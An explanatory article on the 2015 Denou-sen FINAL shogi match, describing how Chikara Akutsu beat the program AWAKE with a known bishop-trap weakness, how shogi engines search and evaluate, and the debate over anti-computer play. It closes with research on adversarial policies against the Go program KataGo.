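# AWAKE at Denou-sen FINAL (2015): a shogi program beaten through a known weakness

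## The match, its rules and the program

On 11 April 2015 the professional shogi player Chikara Akutsu beat the computer program AWAKE in the fifth game of Denou-sen FINAL, winning the match for the professionals by three games to two. AWAKE's developer, Ryoichi Kose, resigned for the program after only 21 moves because Akutsu had led it to play a bishop move that Kose already knew was a mistake.

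Denou-sen (roughly "electric king match") was a series of public matches between shogi professionals and computer programs that began in 2012. FINAL was the last in which a team of five professionals faced five programs. The main organisers were Dwango, the company behind the Japanese video site Niconico, and the Japan Shogi Association, the professionals' organisation. The association had been wary of such contests. In a talk seven weeks after FINAL, the computer scientist Hitoshi Matsubara said that a program called TACOS had a winning position against a professional in September 2005 but lost, and that the next month the association forbade its members to play computers without permission (*人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか*, "How will artificial intelligence change the world?", 2015).

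Ten years later the programs were the favourites. The tables in Takenobu Takizawa's *世界コンピュータ将棋選手権の歴史（６）*, a 2020 history of the main computer tournament, give the earlier Denou-sen results. In 2012 a program beat Kunio Yonenaga, a retired champion who was then the association's president. Teams of five professionals lost by three games to one with a draw in 2013, and by four games to one in 2014. The programs had won eight of the eleven games. FINAL was the only edition the professionals won. The series continued until 2017, as Takizawa records, but with one professional at a time instead of a team, and the program Ponanza won all four of those games.

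### Shogi and its notation

Shogi is the Japanese relative of chess. Two players take turns on a board of nine files by nine ranks, each starting with 20 pieces and trying to checkmate the other's king. Each side has one rook, which moves along files and ranks, and one bishop, which moves along diagonals. Most pieces may promote when they move into, within or out of the three ranks farthest from their owner. A promoted bishop still moves along diagonals and can also step one square forwards, backwards or sideways.

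Shogi differs from chess mainly in the drop. Players keep the pieces they capture and may use a turn to place one on almost any empty square as their own, instead of making an ordinary move. A dropped piece always starts unpromoted, but one dropped in enemy territory can promote on its next move. Exchanges therefore don't permanently remove pieces from play as they do in chess, and after an early trade of bishops both players hold a powerful piece they can drop nearly anywhere.

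Players name a square by its file and then its rank. From the first player's side of the board, the files run from 1 on the right to 9 on the left, and the ranks from 1 at the far edge to 9 at the near edge. Japanese texts write the file as an ordinary digit and the rank as a Chinese numeral, so 2八 is file 2, rank 8, where the first player's rook begins the game. Shogi players count each side's turn as a separate move. Akutsu's game lasted 21 moves, 11 by Akutsu and 10 by AWAKE, while an average game lasts about 115.

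### How programs chose their moves

Drops kept shogi programs weak long after chess programs had become strong. Matsubara put the number of possible games at about 10 to the power of 120 for chess and 10 to the power of 220 for shogi. In a second piece from the same year, *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* (2015) ("Declaration of the end of the computer shogi project"), he wrote that research began in the 1970s and that programs reached the level of a graded amateur in the 1990s, a strong amateur in the 2000s and a professional in the 2010s. By February 2015, according to an analysis he cited, they had caught up with the very best players. He meant this statistically, in that a program would probably win more than it lost over a long run of games but could still lose a particular one.

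The programs that did this had two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search starts from the position on the board, generates the legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, and stops at some depth. The evaluation function gives each position at the end of a line a number saying who stands better and by how much. The program then works backwards on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. If $E(p)$ is the evaluation of position $p$ from the point of view of the player to move, and $p_m$ is the position after move $m$, the value of searching $d$ moves deep is

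$$V_0(p) = E(p), \qquad V_d(p) = \max_m \left[ -V_{d-1}(p_m) \right].$$

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

Doing this in full is far too slow. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer while skipping lines that cannot change the choice. Suppose the program has found that move A leads to at least +50 whatever the opponent does. It then turns to move B and finds that the first reply it examines gives a score of −300. It can abandon B without checking the other replies, because B is already worse than A and no other reply can raise its score. The saving depends on examining good moves first. With 100 legal moves in every position, a full search six moves deep would reach a trillion final positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering would reach about two million. Programs added further shortcuts, and Matsubara gave the search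 depth for shogi as anything from about a dozen moves to several dozen.

The evaluation function was the harder part to build. It is typically a weighted sum with one term for each feature of the position, such as the pieces each side holds or an arrangement of pieces. Matsubara put the number of features at tens of millions to hundreds of millions. Nobody can set that many weights by hand, but Kunihito Hoki's program Bonanza, which won the world computer championship in 2006, showed that they could be learned from records of human games. The learning procedure adjusts the weights until the moves that strong players chose tend to score higher than the alternatives they passed over.

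Hoki published Bonanza's source code in 2009. Takizawa counted five programs using it among the 37 entries in the 2011 championship and ten among the 38 in 2014. Yosuke Demura, the developer of a rival program, still described Bonanza-type evaluation as the mainstream in his 2015 tournament entry, *コンピュータ将棋ソフト「技巧」PR文書*. He also noted that it did not directly account for the king's safety or whose turn it was to move.

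Weights learned from human games are less reliable in positions that strong players seldom reach, because there are few examples to learn from. Matsubara gave the example of a king entering the enemy camp, which was so rare in human records that researchers were having programs play one another to produce enough cases.

Programs also had an opening book, a store of prepared early moves. Dwango and the Japan Shogi Association's rules for a later computer tournament, *第3回 将棋電王トーナメント ルール* (2015), define it as data that can list positions, the sequences leading to them, the moves to play or avoid there, and scores for those moves. A book saves thinking time and guides the program safely through familiar openings. Once the opponent plays a move outside the book, the program depends on search and evaluation again.

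A shogi program searches only a limited number of moves ahead, and its search leaves out any consequence beyond that limit. For example, a piece might enter the enemy camp and win a pawn but have no way out, while the opponent needs a long series of quiet moves to surround and capture it. If the capture falls within the search, the program subtracts the piece and rejects the move. If the capture falls one move later, the final position still has the piece on the board and a pawn gained, so the move gets a good score, an error known as the horizon effect. Developers reduce it by extending the search until a position settles down, but many shogi positions are slow to settle because players have pieces in hand. They can also improve the evaluation function so that it marks down a piece with no retreat, which lowers the score long before the capture comes within range. A strong program therefore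 makes this kind of mistake only when the punishment is too distant for the search and the evaluation function misjudges the position in the meantime.

### Kose's program

Kose entered AWAKE in the annual World Computer Shogi Championship. In 2012 it came fifth of 26 in the first qualifying stage, with five wins and two losses, but did not reach the final. In 2013 it came fifth of 24 in the same stage and again missed the final. In May 2014 it was seeded directly into the second stage, where it won five games, lost four and finished tenth. It missed the eight qualifying places by half a point.

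AWAKE was a little stronger than its tenth place suggests. The programs it beat in that stage included Bonanza, the previous year's champion, and Apery, which narrowly qualified for the final in eighth place and then won the title. Results near the top were close and somewhat noisy, as expected in nine-round events, and they give no reason to think AWAKE was a weak member of the team that played the professionals eleven months later.

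Matsubara noted that the error Akutsu used had already appeared some months before the match, in an open game between AWAKE and an amateur. The rules kept Kose from fixing it.

### The rules of FINAL

In the early matches, developers could use as much computing power as they could find. GPS Shogi, which beat a top-division professional in 2013, ran on about 700 computers, most of them iMacs, according to *現役プロ棋士に勝ち越したコンピュータ将棋* (2013), a technical account of that match. It examined some 280 million positions a second. For 2014 the organisers restricted every program to a single six-core Intel processor, and the developers who gave a figure reported three or four million positions a second on it. The organisers also barred changes to the programs after the preliminary computer tournament of November 2013, and the professionals could train against them from then until the match in the spring.

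FINAL kept all three restrictions in substance. According to Matsubara, each program ran on one fixed PC, and the developers had to submit a final version several months ahead. The organisers then lent that version to the professionals, and no changes were allowed after that. The time limits also stayed the same. Takizawa records that each player had five hours, then one minute per move.

The five-hour limit suited the human side. In the lecture *講演「人工知能について思うこと」*, the professional Kazuki Kimura said that a later match, in 2017, used the same limit because three hours would have been a little short and six would have tired the human player.

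Practice access and the search for quirks both dated from the first Denou-sen. Takizawa reports that before Yonenaga's game in 2012, the developer of his opponent, Bonkras, gave him a PC with the program installed. Bonanza's author told him that if he, moving second, opened with something like king to 6二, programs of the Bonanza family would start to behave strangely. Yonenaga played many practice games and used the move in the game, where he seemed for a while to be containing the program's attack, but he lost. Knowing that a program will play oddly is much less useful than knowing a position in which it will make a specific losing move.

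The loan and the freeze together made the more useful kind of knowledge easier to get. A professional could take the same program he was going to face, on a known type of machine, and repeatedly steer it towards the same position to see how often it went wrong. If the developer learned of the fault in the meantime, he could not fix it. The rules therefore preserved the weakness, whereas in ordinary competition between programs or people, a weakness that everyone has seen tends not to last until the next big game.

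Matsubara described FINAL as effectively a handicap match in the professionals' favor, and wrote that they had "nominally" won. He was not a neutral observer, since he had chaired the Information Processing Society of Japan's project to build a program that could beat the top professionals. Still, his description seems fair, because the limit on hardware, the freeze and the loan all worked against the programs. But the professionals had just lost two team matches in a row, and a program trained on decades of human games already contained a great deal of information about how people play.

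### The line-up and the first four games

The professionals ranged from fifth to eighth dan, on a scale where a new professional starts at fourth and the top grade is ninth. The first move alternated between the two sides, starting with the professionals. The first four games went as follows:

- **Game 1, 14 March:** Shintaro Saito (fifth dan), moving first, beat Apery.
- **Game 2, 21 March:** Takuya Nagase (sixth dan), moving second, beat Selene, which lost by breaking the rules of the game.
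- **Game 3, 28 March:** YaneuraOu, moving second, beat Akira Inaba (seventh dan).
- **Game 4, 4 April:** Ponanza, moving first, beat Yasuaki Murayama (seventh dan).

With the score at 2–2, the game between Akutsu and AWAKE would decide the match. Akutsu had the first move. He was 32 and the highest-ranked of the five human players. He had turned professional at 17, had won two tournaments below the level of the major titles, and had reached eighth dan in February 2014.

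## How the bishop trap worked and how game 5 went

Akutsu planned to leave the square 2八 empty and let AWAKE drop a bishop there. The drop looks good because it attacks a lance (a piece that moves any distance straight forward) and threatens to promote the bishop on the next turn. But the first player can trap the bishop in that corner and eventually capture it. AWAKE made the drop on move 20, and Kose resigned after Akutsu's reply, before the bishop was captured.

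### The corner around 2八

Akutsu moved first, so he was Black and AWAKE was White in the terms English-language writers use. White can drop a bishop on 2八 only after Black's rook has left that square and White has captured Black's bishop. An early exchange of bishops gives White that bishop.

An empty 2八 is normal in the family of openings called ranging rook, where Black moves the rook to the left half of the board and brings the king to the right. The king and its defenders soon guard 2八, but the square can be unguarded for a few moves after the rook leaves. The silver that starts on 3九 must also have moved, because it guards 2八 and could take the bishop.

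The most tempting target for a bishop on 2八 is the lance that starts in the corner on 1九, which usually has no defender. The corner is also in White's promotion zone, so if Black does nothing, White takes the lance and promotes the bishop, winning material by move 22. If the pawn in front of the lance has advanced far enough, Black can save the lance by moving it up the edge behind the pawn, out of the bishop's reach. White can still promote on 1九, but without capturing anything.

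The promoted bishop is then badly placed. In the middle of the board it can move in eight directions, but on 1九 it has only three: up the edge to 1八, sideways to 2九, or along the diagonal through 2八. Black's own pawn on 3七, if it hasn't moved, stops that diagonal after one square. Black therefore needs to guard only a handful of squares to be able to capture the bishop wherever it moves, and can then bring up a piece to attack it in the corner. White's other pieces are at the far end of the board, so the main hope of rescue is to drop pieces nearby, but this early in the game White has little or nothing else in hand.

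How much White loses depends on what the bishop can take before Black captures it. By the usual rough values, a pawn is worth 1 point, a lance 3, a knight 4 and a bishop 8. If White takes the lance and then the knight on 2九, White gets 7 points for 8, which is close to an even trade. If Black saves the lance and guards the knight, White gets at most the knight, and Black ends up with both bishops. Black therefore needs to play with some care, beyond leaving a square empty, for the trap to work.

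AWAKE misevaluated an ordinary-looking drop. People often call the move a bishop sacrifice, but a sacrifice deliberately gives up a piece in return for something, such as an attack on the king. Matsubara marked this game as a "bug loss" in his list of the FINAL results.

### A worked example

The following line of play is invented, including its timing and scores. A bishop is worth 8 points and a promoted bishop 10. The evaluation is White's material minus Black's, including pieces in hand, and it starts at 0. Nothing else on the board is worth taking.

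1. White drops the bishop on 2八. The score is 0.
2. Black moves the lance out of attack. Still 0.
3. White promotes the bishop on 1九. The score rises to +2.
4. Black guards one of the exits.
5. White plays elsewhere.
6. Black guards the last exit.
7. White plays elsewhere.
8. Black attacks the corner.
9. White plays elsewhere.
10. Black captures the promoted bishop. White loses 10 points and Black gains an ordinary bishop worth 8, so the score falls from +2 to −16.

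Suppose White also has a sensible developing move that scores +1 at any search depth. The program's choice then depends on how deep it searches.

| Moves searched | Score of the drop | Score of the developing move | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | +1 | Developing move |
| 3–9 | +2 | +1 | Drop |
| 10 or more | −16 | +1 | Developing move |

Searching deeper can thus make the choice worse before making it better. A two-move search avoids the trap by luck, because it doesn't reach the promotion either.

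The usual remedy is to extend the search until the position settles. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero program, describes how the chess program Stockfish does this. Stockfish treats its raw evaluation as accurate only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks left to resolve. In other positions it continues with what programmers call a quiescence search. In the example, this would let the program detect the bishop's capture with a search one move shorter. After nine moves it is Black's turn and the capture is available, so the extra search finds it and the score falls to −16 at once. After four, six or eight moves the extra search finds nothing, because Black's preparations are all quiet moves and the bishop is still on the board.

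A better evaluation would help much more. If the program subtracted 5 points for a promoted bishop with no safe square to move to, the score after move 6 would be −3 instead of +2, and a six-move search would already reject the drop.

### Was it the search or the evaluation?

Matsubara documents AWAKE's mistake and Akutsu's use of it. He puts the word "bug" in quotation marks and does not say which part of the program was at fault, so any account of what happened inside it is an inference from how such programs work.

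AWAKE's search presumably rated the drop above every other move it considered, since a program plays the move with the highest score. The move could instead have come straight from the opening book, but that seems unlikely because strong players would have little reason to make such a drop.

It is harder to say why the score was so high. The example above takes ten moves, and shogi programs in 2015 searched about a dozen or more moves ahead, so they should have been able to find a trap that short. The real capture may have been further off. The quoted search depth is also a little misleading, because programs search promising lines much more deeply than unpromising ones. Guarding a square in one's own corner looks unpromising, so a program could search twenty moves ahead in other lines and still stop too early in the one that lost the bishop.

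The evaluation function was probably to blame as well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* lists mobility and trapped pieces among the features that Stockfish's developers built in by hand. The Bonanza-type functions common in shogi instead gave learned weights mainly to combinations of a king and two other pieces. Whether a bishop in the corner can escape often depends on four or five pieces together, and a sum over small groups captures that only roughly. If AWAKE's function was of this type, it may have given the promoted bishop close to its normal value even after the exits had closed. Human games would not have corrected the weights much, because strong players seldom let a bishop get stuck like this.

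Shogi programmers already knew the general problem well. Yoichi Ishikawa's 2014 student thesis, *コンピュータ将棋における水平線効果の対策に関する考察* ("A study of countermeasures to the horizon effect in computer shogi"), reported that existing remedies reduced the horizon effect without eliminating it. One remedy extended the search by two moves, and another was called Strong Horizon Effect Killer. Ishikawa was mostly concerned with a slightly different form of the error, in which a program is already losing something and plays delaying moves until the loss falls beyond its search depth. AWAKE was not delaying a loss, because the bishop was in no danger until the program dropped it.

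Ishikawa also gave several experienced players two positions from real games, each just before a program made a horizon-effect mistake, and asked what they would play. Nobody chose the program's move, and the players suggested at least four different moves in each position. More than half looked at the overall formation and considered whether to attack or defend before working out any particular line, but they still disagreed about whether to attack, defend or wait. Ishikawa concluded that these errors tend to arise where the best move is unclear. Two positions are very little evidence, but the finding fits the AWAKE case. On move 20 of a quiet opening, many moves score about the same, so a small false bonus for a promoted bishop can be enough to make the program rank the wrong move first.

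### How the weakness became known

By April both Kose, the developer, and Akutsu, the opponent, knew about the mistake. Kose had seen it in AWAKE's open game against an amateur, as Matsubara points out, and Akutsu had found it while preparing.

The amateur's game showed that the program could make the mistake, but Akutsu needed to know how reliably it would do so again before depending on it in the deciding game. A program may not always choose the same move in the same position. When two moves have nearly equal scores, small differences in thinking time, or in how the processor's cores share the work, can change its choice.

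It helped Akutsu that the trap came so early. AWAKE made only nine moves before the drop. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it had a 95% chance of playing the expected move each time and that any other move spoiled the plan. The chance of reaching the position would be

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63.$$

For a trap on move 60, AWAKE would first have to make 29 expected moves, and the chance would fall to

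$$0.95^{29} \approx 0.23.$$

The real odds were probably better than this simple estimate, because a player can often reach the same position by a different order of moves. Practice on the borrowed copy would show which orders worked, what happened when AWAKE did not fall into the trap, and whether Black still had a playable game with the rook gone from 2八.

### The game on 11 April

By move 19 Akutsu had the position he wanted, with 2八 open and a bishop in AWAKE's hand. AWAKE dropped the bishop on 2八 on move 20, Akutsu replied, and Kose resigned. The ten games in the 2013 and 2014 team matches had lasted between 83 and 230 moves, so the game that settled FINAL was about a quarter as long as the shortest.

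Shogi players normally resign once they see no realistic hope of winning, and professionals rarely play on until checkmate. But Kose resigned very early even by that standard. AWAKE had not yet lost the bishop, and its king was in no danger. Matsubara thought a long fight should still have followed.

Kose, not the program, decided to resign. AWAKE had just picked the drop as its best move, so its own score can hardly have been bad enough to call for resignation, and it would almost certainly have played on. The score did not reflect that the drop was a mistake, but Kose had seen this mistake before and could expect Akutsu to know how to punish it.

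Kose resigned with the match tied at 2–2, partly because he expected AWAKE to lose the bishop. According to Matsubara, he also meant the resignation as a protest. This would explain the timing, because a developer who only wanted the best result would have let the program continue. AWAKE would have had some free moves while Black spent time capturing the bishop, and programs were especially dangerous late in the game, when the players start looking for checkmate. It still had some chance, though probably a poor one, against a well-prepared professional with an extra bishop.

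## The dispute over anti-computer play

The dispute is over anti-computer play, which means choosing moves that exploit a program's weaknesses rather than moves that are best against a strong human. Akutsu clearly did this when he left 2八 empty for the bishop. A strong human would probably have left the square alone, and Akutsu would have gained nothing from the plan. He broke no rule by using what he had learned from his practice copy of AWAKE.

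### Objections to the plan

Some of the unease concerns professionals' duty to the public. The Japan Shogi Association restricted games against computers in 2005, saying it wanted to protect its members' dignity and make the most of computer shogi as a business opportunity. Kimura divides a professional's work into competing in tournaments and popularising the game, which includes teaching amateurs and explaining games to audiences. A public match against a program involves both, but a 21-move trap does little to popularise shogi.

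At least one earlier player, the women's titleholder Ichiyo Shimizu, said she had tried to play her best against a program, as if she were facing a human. She lost that 2010 game in 86 moves to Akara, a system in which four programs voted on each move.

The reply is that professionals are competitors first. Kimura took 12 years to become a professional and said he thought only about getting stronger. The association had picked Akutsu to win a game for a team that had lost two years running, and losing in a more conventional style probably wouldn't have protected anyone's dignity. The plan also took careful practice, though it tested little of what makes a professional strong over a whole game.

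A second complaint is that Akutsu's win proved nothing about professionals, because an amateur had already caught AWAKE in the same way. That seems right, but it doesn't make the win unfair, since shogi players reuse one another's opening ideas all the time. The amateur's game even gave Kose a warning that he would not have had if Akutsu had found the fault in private, though under the freeze he could only hope that Akutsu would choose something else.

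The audience also missed out on most of a game. In the 2014 match, which had the same time limits, play began at ten in the morning and the two sides together used about five to ten hours of thinking time per game. People watched partly to see what the programs would come up with. Akira Watanabe, one of the leading professionals, wrote that a human could not have thought of some of Ponanza's moves that year. He wasn't sure they were the best moves, but he felt he was watching something incredible. The 2013 technical account of the GPS Shogi match likewise credited Bonanza with showing, in its 2007 loss to Watanabe, that it could produce a game worth appreciating.

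Kose is partly responsible for that, because he could have let AWAKE play on. But the rest of the game would probably have been lopsided, so Akutsu's plan had already partly spoiled the contest.

### Reasons to play it

Akutsu's defenders can point out that studying an opponent is an ordinary part of the game. Before his 2007 game against Bonanza, Watanabe studied its earlier games and correctly predicted its opening. He won even though the program was stronger than he had prepared for. Hoki had improved it in the meantime, and it ran on a faster computer.

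That example also shows how ordinary preparation differs from preparing for AWAKE. Unlike AWAKE, Watanabe's opponent could change between the games he studied and the game he played. Studying an opponent's habits is normal, but it gives a large extra advantage when the opponent is unable to drop a bad one.

The state of the match gave Akutsu a strong reason to use that advantage. Before game 5, the professionals had won four of the 14 games in the three team matches, with one draw. In ordinary play, they had often started well and then made mistakes. *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (Japan Times, 2013) reported that Shinichi Sato had the better position against Ponanza until the middle of the game and then began making mistakes. A plan that could win a bishop in the opening left much less time for such mistakes.

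A rough calculation shows how tempting the trap was. Suppose Akutsu had a 30% chance of winning with ordinary play. With the trap, suppose he would win 90% of the time if AWAKE dropped the bishop, but only 20% if it didn't, because he had arranged his pieces less well than he could have. If $q$ is the chance of the drop, the trap is the better choice when

$$0.9q + 0.2(1-q) > 0.3,$$

which means $q > 1/7$. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the trap would have been worth trying even if it worked only occasionally. Akutsu could also use the borrowed copy to estimate $q$ before committing himself. With the score at 2–2, his chance of winning the game was the team's chance of winning the match.

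Kose's agreement to enter a frozen version also matters, because he must have known that professionals would make the obvious use of the loan and look for the program's weaknesses. But his agreement carries limited weight, since the alternative was to stay out of the event, and a developer can accept a rule while hoping that nobody will use it in the least interesting way.

Developers also let program faults decide games in their own championship. Takizawa records that in the 2013 final, GPS Shogi had a winning position against Bonanza but ran out of time and lost. Bonanza, Ponanza and GPS Shogi all finished with five wins and two losses, and Bonanza took the title on a tie-break. A win would have made GPS Shogi the outright champion, but the result stood. The comparison with AWAKE is imperfect, because Akutsu deliberately steered AWAKE towards its mistake.

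### Earlier cases

Anti-computer play had been part of Denou-sen from the start, when Yonenaga moved his king to 6二 against Bonkras, partly to take the program out of its opening book. He first tried the move in a public practice game in December 2011, with 15 minutes on each clock, and lost in 85 moves. He played it again in the match the next month and lost in 113.

This is a useful precedent because neither Yonenaga, the association's president, nor Hoki, a developer, seems to have thought it improper to choose a move in order to confuse the program. But Yonenaga still had to outplay Bonkras over a long game, whereas Akutsu could expect to win a bishop.

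Hiroyuki Miura, then ranked second in the top division, took the opposite approach against GPS Shogi in 2013. He relied on established opening theory instead of looking for moves that would trouble a computer. Both sides built the same kind of defensive formation, GPS Shogi attacked quickly, and Miura resigned after 102 moves and more than eight hours. He said afterwards that he would have started preparing earlier and with more urgency if he had known how strong the program was. His comment somewhat supports Akutsu's decision to prepare thoroughly, although Miura did not say that he should have set a trap.

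Chess also had a well-known case in 2008, when the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then one of the strongest chess programs, in a fast online game of 271 moves. He blocked the position and moved his pieces back and forth until Rybka, which evaluated its own side as better, opened the position to avoid a draw and lost. Nakamura was exploiting a weakness common to chess programs at the time, which evaluated blocked positions poorly. People tend to enjoy the game as a joke at the computer's expense, perhaps because no team result depended on it and the program played on to the end.

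### The player or the match design

Much of the complaint about Akutsu is actually about the match design. Lending him the program and barring changes to it made a repeatable opening mistake extremely valuable, especially with only one game per pairing, so a player was likely to use one.

The organisers had some reason to think this would not spoil the match. The professionals had lost heavily in 2014 under the same arrangement, and two rematches suggested that familiarity with a program sometimes helped but did not guarantee a win. In December 2013 Kohei Funae beat the same version of Tsutsukana that had beaten him in April. In July 2014 Tatsuya Sugai played a second game against Shueso, which had also beaten him, and lost again after almost 20 hours.

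After the amateur's game exposed the fault in AWAKE, the organisers could have let Kose repair it and lend Akutsu a new copy. That would have removed the trap, but Akutsu would have lost the benefit of some of his practice, and a change made to fix one move could have altered AWAKE's play in many other positions. The organisers would also have needed a way to ensure that the repair didn't make the program stronger in general. Every other developer could then reasonably have asked to make a repair too.

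The organisers could also have withheld the programs altogether, but the professionals would then have faced largely unknown opponents, while the developers could study decades of the professionals' games. Drawing a starting position by lot on the day would have made any single opening trap much less useful. But choosing an opening is part of shogi, and a match without that choice would have been a different kind of test.

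None of these designs is clearly fair to both sides. The one the organisers chose favoured preparation, and Akutsu prepared well. It was unrealistic to expect a player to give up his best chance in the deciding game for the audience's sake, although he could have played a normal game, as Miura did, and people who wanted to see one had reason to be disappointed. If the organisers wanted both sides to play at full strength, they needed rules that made doing so the best way to win.

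### What followed

The organisers had named the match FINAL before it began, so the dispute did not end the team format. In the one-on-one matches that replaced the team format, the two sides played two games and swapped who moved first, so an opening trap that worked only for the side moving first could win at most one game.

Takayuki Yamasaki, who held a new title called Eio, played Ponanza in April and May 2016. Each player had eight hours per game, spread over two days. In 2017 the Eio holder was Amahiko Sato, who also held Meijin, shogi's oldest title, so Ponanza's victory in every game left little doubt about which side was stronger.

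Kose competed again within a month of the game against Akutsu, at the World Computer Shogi Championship on 3–5 May 2015. AWAKE came second in the second qualifying stage with seven wins, a draw and a loss. Takizawa's tables show that it beat Ponanza in that stage, which was Ponanza's only loss of the event. In the final, AWAKE won four games, drew one and lost two. It finished third behind Ponanza and NineDayFever, and ahead of Apery and Selene, the other two programs that had lost to professionals in FINAL. It did not reach the top three in 2016 or 2017.

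The 2020 film *AWAKE* tells a fictional story loosely inspired by the match, about a young man called Eiichi who gives up training to be a professional because he cannot beat his rival. According to Asian Movie Pulse, it was Atsuhiro Yamada's first feature as a director, and the project won a new directors' award from 241 submissions.

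## What the loss shows about strong programs with weak spots

AWAKE lost to Akutsu in 2015, the year the strength of shogi programs became hard to dispute. Three weeks later it came third out of 39 at the World Computer Shogi Championship. According to Akinori Kubo's essay on the Denou-sen series, *揺れ動くアナロジー* (2016) ("Shifting analogies"), programs won ten games, lost five and drew one over the four events from 2012 to 2015. Three of the five losses came in FINAL, and two of those, Selene's and AWAKE's, were each decided by a single fault in the program.

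In November 2015 the Information Processing Society of Japan closed its shogi project, which it had begun for its 50th anniversary. Matsubara declared that the project had in effect achieved its aim, although no top professional had played a program since the project began. In his talk that May, he had said that a program would win a series against Yoshiharu Habu, the most successful player of the era, if a serious effort were made. He had also said that in five or six years no human would be able to win.

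### How a strong program can have a repeatable error

A rating or a tournament place is an average over the positions that ordinary opponents happen to produce. Suppose a program wins a share $w$ of its games, except that it always loses once the opponent reaches one particular position. If the opponent reaches that position in a share $r$ of games, the program's overall winning rate is

$$W = (1-r)\,w.$$

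With $w = 0.7$ and $r = 0.001$, $W$ is 0.6993. The fault lowers the program's rating by about half a point on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players, and a test of 100 games has a 90% chance of missing it. But an opponent who knows the position and can reach it in nine games out of ten reduces $W$ to 0.07.

AWAKE's opponents in the tournament were other programs, which had little reason to leave 2八 open for a bishop, so $r$ was probably close to zero in those games. Its third place is therefore almost no evidence about the trap. Kose was also free to change AWAKE after the match, so the version that came third may no longer have had the fault.

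Results like these don't reliably rank players by strength. An amateur beat AWAKE, AWAKE beat Ponanza in May, and Ponanza, as Kimura points out, won every game it played against professionals from 2013 onwards, but this doesn't mean that the amateur was stronger than the professionals.

### What made the error exploitable

The bishop trap worked because the position was rare in ordinary play but easy to reach on purpose. If it had been common, Kose would probably have found the fault before he submitted the program. Akutsu could rely on the trap because Black set it up early, mostly by arranging Black's own pieces, and didn't need a long series of unusual replies from AWAKE.

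The loss also depended on AWAKE repeating its mistake. A person who had fallen for the drop against an amateur would be unlikely to do so again in a deciding game a few months later, but the frozen version of AWAKE could not learn from the earlier game.

Free practice let Akutsu check all this, but practice alone did not guarantee a win. Before the 2016 match Yamasaki studied a borrowed copy of Ponanza, as Takizawa records in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May, 2016)*, and still lost both games. Either Ponanza had no comparable fault or Yamasaki did not find one. Searching for a fault also takes a lot of work. Kimura did not want to play in the series because preparing for a program would have been a burden on top of his tournament games.

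### What would have fixed it

The simplest repair was an opening-book entry that ruled out the drop in the known position. That would have stopped an exact repeat of the amateur's game, but Akutsu could have looked for a slightly different position that the entry didn't cover, perhaps with one pawn a square further on. A broader ban on early bishop drops at 2八 would have covered more cases, but it would also have made AWAKE reject the drop when it was good.

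Random variation would have made AWAKE harder to steer. In the earlier illustration, a 95% chance of each expected move gave Akutsu a 63% chance of reaching the trap. At 80% per move the figure falls to

$$0.8^9 \approx 0.13,$$

which is just below the one in seven at which, on the invented figures used earlier, the trap stopped being worth trying. The trouble is that the program would have to play something unexpected one time in five, and its second choice is sometimes much worse than its first. The fault would also still be there for anyone with several attempts.

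Surprise can ruin an opponent's preparation. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost the first game of a match against the program KataGo. He said afterwards that its third move had undone everything he had prepared (*第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, *Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026). KataGo surprised him with a good move, which is better than choosing one at random.

A deep enough search would have exposed AWAKE's mistake, since the capture of the bishop was a finite number of moves away. But even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search with 100 legal moves per position needs about 100 times as much work to look two moves further. Real programs discard enough moves to need much less work than that, but AWAKE had one PC and five hours. A program that searches further can also still fall into a longer trap. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes computer-generated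 chess positions in which Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line, probably because the crowded boards give it so many lines to examine.

Training on positions with trapped bishops addresses the cause more directly, provided the evaluation function can represent what is wrong with them. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes a program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, that regularly fell for basic opening traps. Its old evaluation gave each piece a value based on its square. Its developers replaced that evaluation with an NNUE, a small neural network that can be updated with little computation after each move. The new version won 65% of its games against the old one and, by their account, had no such weaknesses. This is encouraging for faults like AWAKE's, but playing well against familiar traps is weak evidence that nobody could find a new trap.

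Retraining can also weaken a program elsewhere. Programmers told Kimura that their improvements often caused losses in unexpected places, and that they couldn't tell whether a small change by itself had worked.

### Selene's fault was of another kind

Selene's loss to Nagase in game 2 looks similar but had a simpler cause. *ルール通りに動くゲームAIの作成* ("Making a game AI that follows the rules"), a set of slides from Kindai University's 情報論理工学研究室, a computer science laboratory, shows the position. Nagase captured Selene's pawn on 2七 with a bishop, giving check, and chose not to promote. Selene did not recognise the unpromoted move, played a silver to 2二 and left its king in check, which loses the game at once.

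Promotion only adds to a bishop's moves, so players almost always promote. According to the slides, programmers easily forget the option of leaving it unpromoted. That option can be useful because shogi forbids giving checkmate by dropping a pawn. In a 1983 game against Yasuharu Oyama, Koji Tanigawa left a bishop unpromoted. If he had promoted it, a pawn drop he made a few moves later would have been an illegal checkmate.

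Selene therefore had a programming fault, whereas AWAKE wrongly evaluated a legal move that it could generate. Searching deeper would not have helped Selene if the program left the move out at every depth. Adding the missing moves would have fixed Selene's problem completely, and a developer could test the repair against the rules of shogi. AWAKE's developer had no list of correct evaluations to test against.

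### The same question in Go

AWAKE was a 2015 program, and two studies of KataGo tested whether much stronger programs still make such mistakes. KataGo combines a search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win, and it learned mainly by playing itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in those games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. This was similar to Akutsu's practice on a borrowed copy, but automated and on a much larger scale.

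The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass too early. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. Up to this point, the repair had worked as a book entry might have for AWAKE.

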